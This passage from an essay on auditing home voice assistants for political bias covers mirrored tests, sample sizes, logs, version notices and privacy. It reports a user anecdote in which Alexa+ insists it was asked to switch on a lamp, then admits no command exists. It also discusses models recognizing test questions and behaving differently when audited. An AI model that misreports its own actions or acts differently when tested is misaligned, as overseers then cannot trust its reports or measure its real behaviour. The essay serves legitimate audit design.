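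Omissions require the same comparison. Before each briefing, the auditor could save the main stories from the available sources and check which ones the speaker read out. Including most stories that embarrassed one party but few that embarrassed the other might indicate bias, but the newspapers may have given the first party's troubles more space. The auditor should therefore compare stories of similar prominence, and compare homes on the same morning, since a resignation or a war changes everyone's briefing.

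To audit an assistant that joins conversations, the auditor can replace the mirrored prompt with a mirrored conversation, starting from research on proactive speech agents. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that takes part in group conversations and tests it on synthetic ones containing known gaps, errors and self-corrections. The agent stayed silent 97% of the time when the group resolved an issue itself. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes testing whether voice agents stay silent until a topic the user chose comes up.

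These tests measure whether an agent speaks at the right moment. A political audit would also measure whom the agent interrupts. The auditor could write a dinner conversation in which one speaker overstates a Democratic senator's record on jobs, and a second version with the same error about a Republican, then play each version 50 times near the device. If the assistant corrected the first error 40 times and the second 10 times, it would be favoring the Republican's supporters, even if every correction was true. An audit that checked only the accuracy of the assistant's remarks would miss this bias.

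Auditors can also run mirrored tests of an assistant's actions. Ring's doorbell feature asks ordinary visitors for more information to decide whether they need the resident's attention, and residents can give it instructions for "solicitors", the American term for people who sell or canvass door to door. Two volunteers, one canvassing for each party, could ring the same bell and use the same words, and auditors could check whether the assistant alerts the resident to both.

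These tests are slower than asking questions. An occupancy routine starts only when someone walks into the laboratory, and Amazon's devices wait about seven minutes without a signal before treating a room as empty. If an auditor has to wait that long before each entrance, they can test at most about 25 entrances in a three-hour evening, compared with 80 spoken questions in 2019.

Every household also has its own history, which makes a single demonstration almost impossible to interpret. At the Japanese launch, the presenter asked Alexa+ whether it preferred the savory pancakes of Osaka or those of Hiroshima. It chose Hiroshima, which pleased the presenter, who comes from there. The audience couldn't tell whether Alexa+ had used her background, chosen at random or followed a rehearsed script.

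### Can the family supervise it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance and reviewing the results afterward misses errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, argues that supervision has limits, because emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible, and close supervision removes some of the autonomy that makes an agent useful.

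Both points apply at home. A family can cancel a restaurant booking, but a person who hears the wrong polling date and leaves for work may never hear the correction. Asking for confirmation works for bookings and purchases, but it works badly for news, because a question like "Would you like to hear about the senator's arrest?" already tells the listener about the arrest.

Jarvis has a mode in which it raises its hand and waits for permission to speak. A smart speaker could request permission with a chime, which the family could ignore and an auditor could count. But the auditor would learn nothing from the chimes about stories the device never offered.

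### How many homes does it take?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether conservative and progressive homes get differently slanted briefings, and expects a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, as small as the shift in the Princeton audit. The number of independent items needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

The 1.960 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Halving the expected difference to 0.05 quadruples the required sample size to about 6,280.

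At the 2019 pace, one laboratory speaker could produce the 3,140 answers for both groups in 40 evenings, but all the answers would come from one device in one place. Even if the auditor gave it a conservative account and then a progressive one, the auditor would have precise measurements of two accounts and almost no evidence about conservative and progressive homes in general.

Real homes can each supply several items, but items from the same home tend to resemble one another. The auditor therefore has to multiply 1,570 by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per home and ρ is the share of the variation in slant that lies between homes. The right value of ρ for household assistants is unknown, so this table tries two:

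| Items per home | Homes per group if ρ = 0.05 | Homes per group if ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 5 | 377 | 566 |
| 20 | 154 | 377 |
| 100 | 94 | 327 |

Collecting more items from each home soon stops helping. Even with unlimited items per home, the auditor would need at least 79 homes per group in the first case and 314 in the second. A pilot that estimates ρ could save a lot of money.

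The Princeton team was able to use only 160 people because comparing each person's answers with memory on and off removes most of the differences between people. If the two scores from each home have a correlation of 0.8, about 314 pairs are enough, whereas two separate groups would need 1,570 items each. A setting that turned off an ambient agent's memory would help auditors a lot, provided it really stopped the agent from using information about the household. This comparison would measure the effect of memory, but not every difference between conservative and progressive homes.

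### Six proposals

The failures of Alexa, Alice and the toys suggest six changes that would make ambient agents easier to check. Each would have exposed some of those failures and missed others:

| Proposal | What it would have exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers and change notices | The late-2023 upgrade behind Alexa's Harris answers | The missing name on Amazon's list of blocked requests |
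| Test accounts from the provider for each market | Alexa's different treatment of Trump and Harris, before the video | Effects of a real family's memories |
| Searchable household logs | Questions that a device misheard, and answers that a filter suppressed | Stories that a briefing left out |
| Standing panels in several countries | Small average shifts, and repairs that fixed only some questions | Rare answers that the panel never triggered |
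| The underlying model's name on the box | The Chinese model in Miiloo | Faults in the provider's own scripts and filters |
| Public incident reports | The quiet repairs of Alexa, with their dates and causes | Slant that nobody noticed |

Change notices already exist in a weak form. Google (2026) publishes dated release notes for its home products, and some would help an auditor a good deal. In November 2025 it reported reducing cases where Gemini wrongly replied that it couldn't find any recent news. An auditor who had scored those replies as refusals would have learned that some were faults. In March 2026 Google announced that Gemini would use the owner's home address for local news, which matters to anyone comparing country markers. According to 9to5Google, another update loosened the filters on some answers for adults, such as cocktail recipes.

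Google said in the same March notes that answers now came from "more recent Gemini Models", without naming them. It also warns that Gemini helps write the notes and that they may need correcting. A better system would give every combination of model, instructions, filters and news sources its own number, and attach that number to each reply. An auditor could then tell when two answers came from different software, without the provider having to reveal the instructions. Without such a number, even a major change can go unrecorded. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that many users discovered the switch only when their speakers began to behave differently.

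Logs need to cover what the agent did as well as what the user said. TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’* reports a user's complaint that Alexa+ had turned on a lamp unasked. Alexa+ insisted that the user had requested this, then said it could find no recent voice command in its activity log. This is one person's story from Reddit, and a household routine or another family member may have switched on the lamp, but a log of voice commands can't show which explanation is right. A useful entry would record what triggered the action, the software version, the sources and whether a filter had intervened.

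Google has begun to offer one of these details. In *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, Keverenge (2026) reports that owners of some smart displays will be able to tap "Sources" to see which websites Gemini used. Saving this list in the account history would also make it available to owners of speakers without screens.

A label naming the model would be cheap but would give buyers limited information. Alexa+ runs on models from two companies, so a label naming both would not show which one answered a given question. Models also change after the sale. TechInsights' *Google I/O 2026* reports that Google upgraded Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1, which would have made any earlier label out of date. The box could name the model in use at the time of sale and include a link to the name of the current one.

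A panel has to ask planned questions as well as record ordinary life. In the six weeks before Amazon fixed the Harris answers, users reportedly asked for reasons to vote for Harris only 225 times. EMARKETER forecasts that 22.7% of Americans, or roughly 77 million people, will use Alexa this year. If Alexa had a similar number of users in 2024, a panel of 1,000 people who only used their speakers as usual would have had about a 0.3% chance of recording one of those requests. A panel that asked about every candidate once a week would probably have found the problem in its first week.

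Paying participants in such a panel would cost only about $6,200 a round. That assumes two groups of 154 homes in each of five countries, or 1,540 homes, each spending 20 minutes on 20 questions at $12 an hour, the rate Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid chatbot users. Recruitment, translation and technical help would cost much more. Starting soon also matters because Google plans to retire its old Assistant from home devices in August 2027, after which nobody will be able to measure how its political answers differed from Gemini's.

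Incident reports would take the least new research. After a serious political error, the provider would publish the question, the answer, the dates, the cause and how many times users heard the answer. Amazon could apparently count the requests about Trump and Harris when Congress wanted an explanation, so it could presumably give the public similar counts. But the provider would decide what qualifies as an incident, so an outside body should be able to submit a recording and get a published reply.

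### What if the provider recognizes the test?

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A provider that issued test accounts could do something similar with political questions. It could do so without intending to deceive anyone, for example if its engineers gave the test accounts the newest software.

An auditor can check whether the official accounts answer as ordinary speakers do by buying speakers in shops and asking both the same questions. About 200 independent answers from each would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 10% from one of 20%. Detecting a difference as small as the Princeton one would again take about 1,570 from each. Official accounts are therefore best for broad searches, such as asking about every candidate in 20 countries, and shop-bought speakers are best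 for confirming what those searches find.

Audits are harder to disguise from ambient agents. Amazon's devices can detect people through ultrasound, cameras, touch and voice, and a synthetic voice speaking every minute in a room where nobody moves doesn't resemble ordinary use in a kitchen. The language model may also recognize a test from its wording, as several models did when Törnberg and Schimmel gave them multiple-choice questions. Panels in real homes are the best protection against both problems, because the test questions arrive among requests for timers and music.

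### Privacy inside the home

Logs that help auditors can also help people spy on a spouse or others in the home. Gemini can already tell a user when the nanny came home, according to 9to5Google. If a speaker kept a searchable record of everything said to it, one member of a household could look up another's questions about abortion, divorce or a banned party. In Russia, the security service might also read that record.

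Most of an audit doesn't need transcripts of what people said. The provider could store the technical details (time, trigger, version, sources and filter result) separately from the transcript, and let families share only those details. The auditor would see that a filter had blocked an answer at 7:14 but not what the answer was about. To learn which topics the filter blocks, the auditor could ask the assistant planned questions, whose wording is already known. Individual profiles could keep each user's transcripts private from the account owner, though small children probably need an exception. Each user should also be able to delete a transcript.

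Even technical details reveal private information, since a list of news sources may show a family's politics and a list of triggers shows when the house is empty. Amazon says that its devices detect presence themselves and send only a signal to its servers, so a log of those signals would be a more lasting record than the feature needs. Deleting the details after 30 days would limit the damage, but an auditor could then not use them to trace a fault any further back.

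### Can a small toy maker afford this?

A company that sells 5,000 talking bears can't run test accounts in 20 countries. If the law required it, large providers would comply and many small ones would leave the market or ignore the rule. Exempting small companies altogether would be worse, because some of the most alarming answers have come from cheap toys.

Printing the model's name, showing a version number and answering a complaint cost little. Standing test accounts and detailed logs cost more, and could be required only of providers with, say, more than 100,000 active devices. The developer of the underlying model could take on some of the work. It already receives each question and returns each answer, so it could attach a version number to every reply and offer one test service for all the toys built on its model. That service would still miss whatever the toy maker added, so the maker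 would have to keep its own record of those additions.

### When the auditor is a government

The Russian officials who complained about Alice in 2024 were, in a sense, auditing it. With official test accounts, they could have checked every update within hours. Mandatory incident reporting might have required Yandex to disclose that Alice had once blamed Russia for the war.

Democracies face this risk too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", which gives officials some power to define what neutral means. Republicans in Congress had good reason to ask why Alexa praised only Harris, but a committee could use the same powers to press Amazon into removing a true answer that its members disliked.

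It helps to separate the power to inspect an assistant from the power to change its answers. A regulator could require Amazon to disclose version numbers and let outsiders test Alexa, without being able to order a particular answer. Publishing the questions, recordings and scoring rules would let people who distrust the regulator rescore the answers. Mirrored tests are also harder to abuse than tests with an answer key, because officials could write the key to suit themselves. Questions about polling dates and certified results do need an answer key, but officials have the least room to invent answers on those subjects.

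These safeguards depend on courts and newspapers that can resist the government. Where they can't, test accounts and incident reports are likely to help censors more than households. An outside auditor there would do better to buy the speaker abroad and test it without telling anyone.
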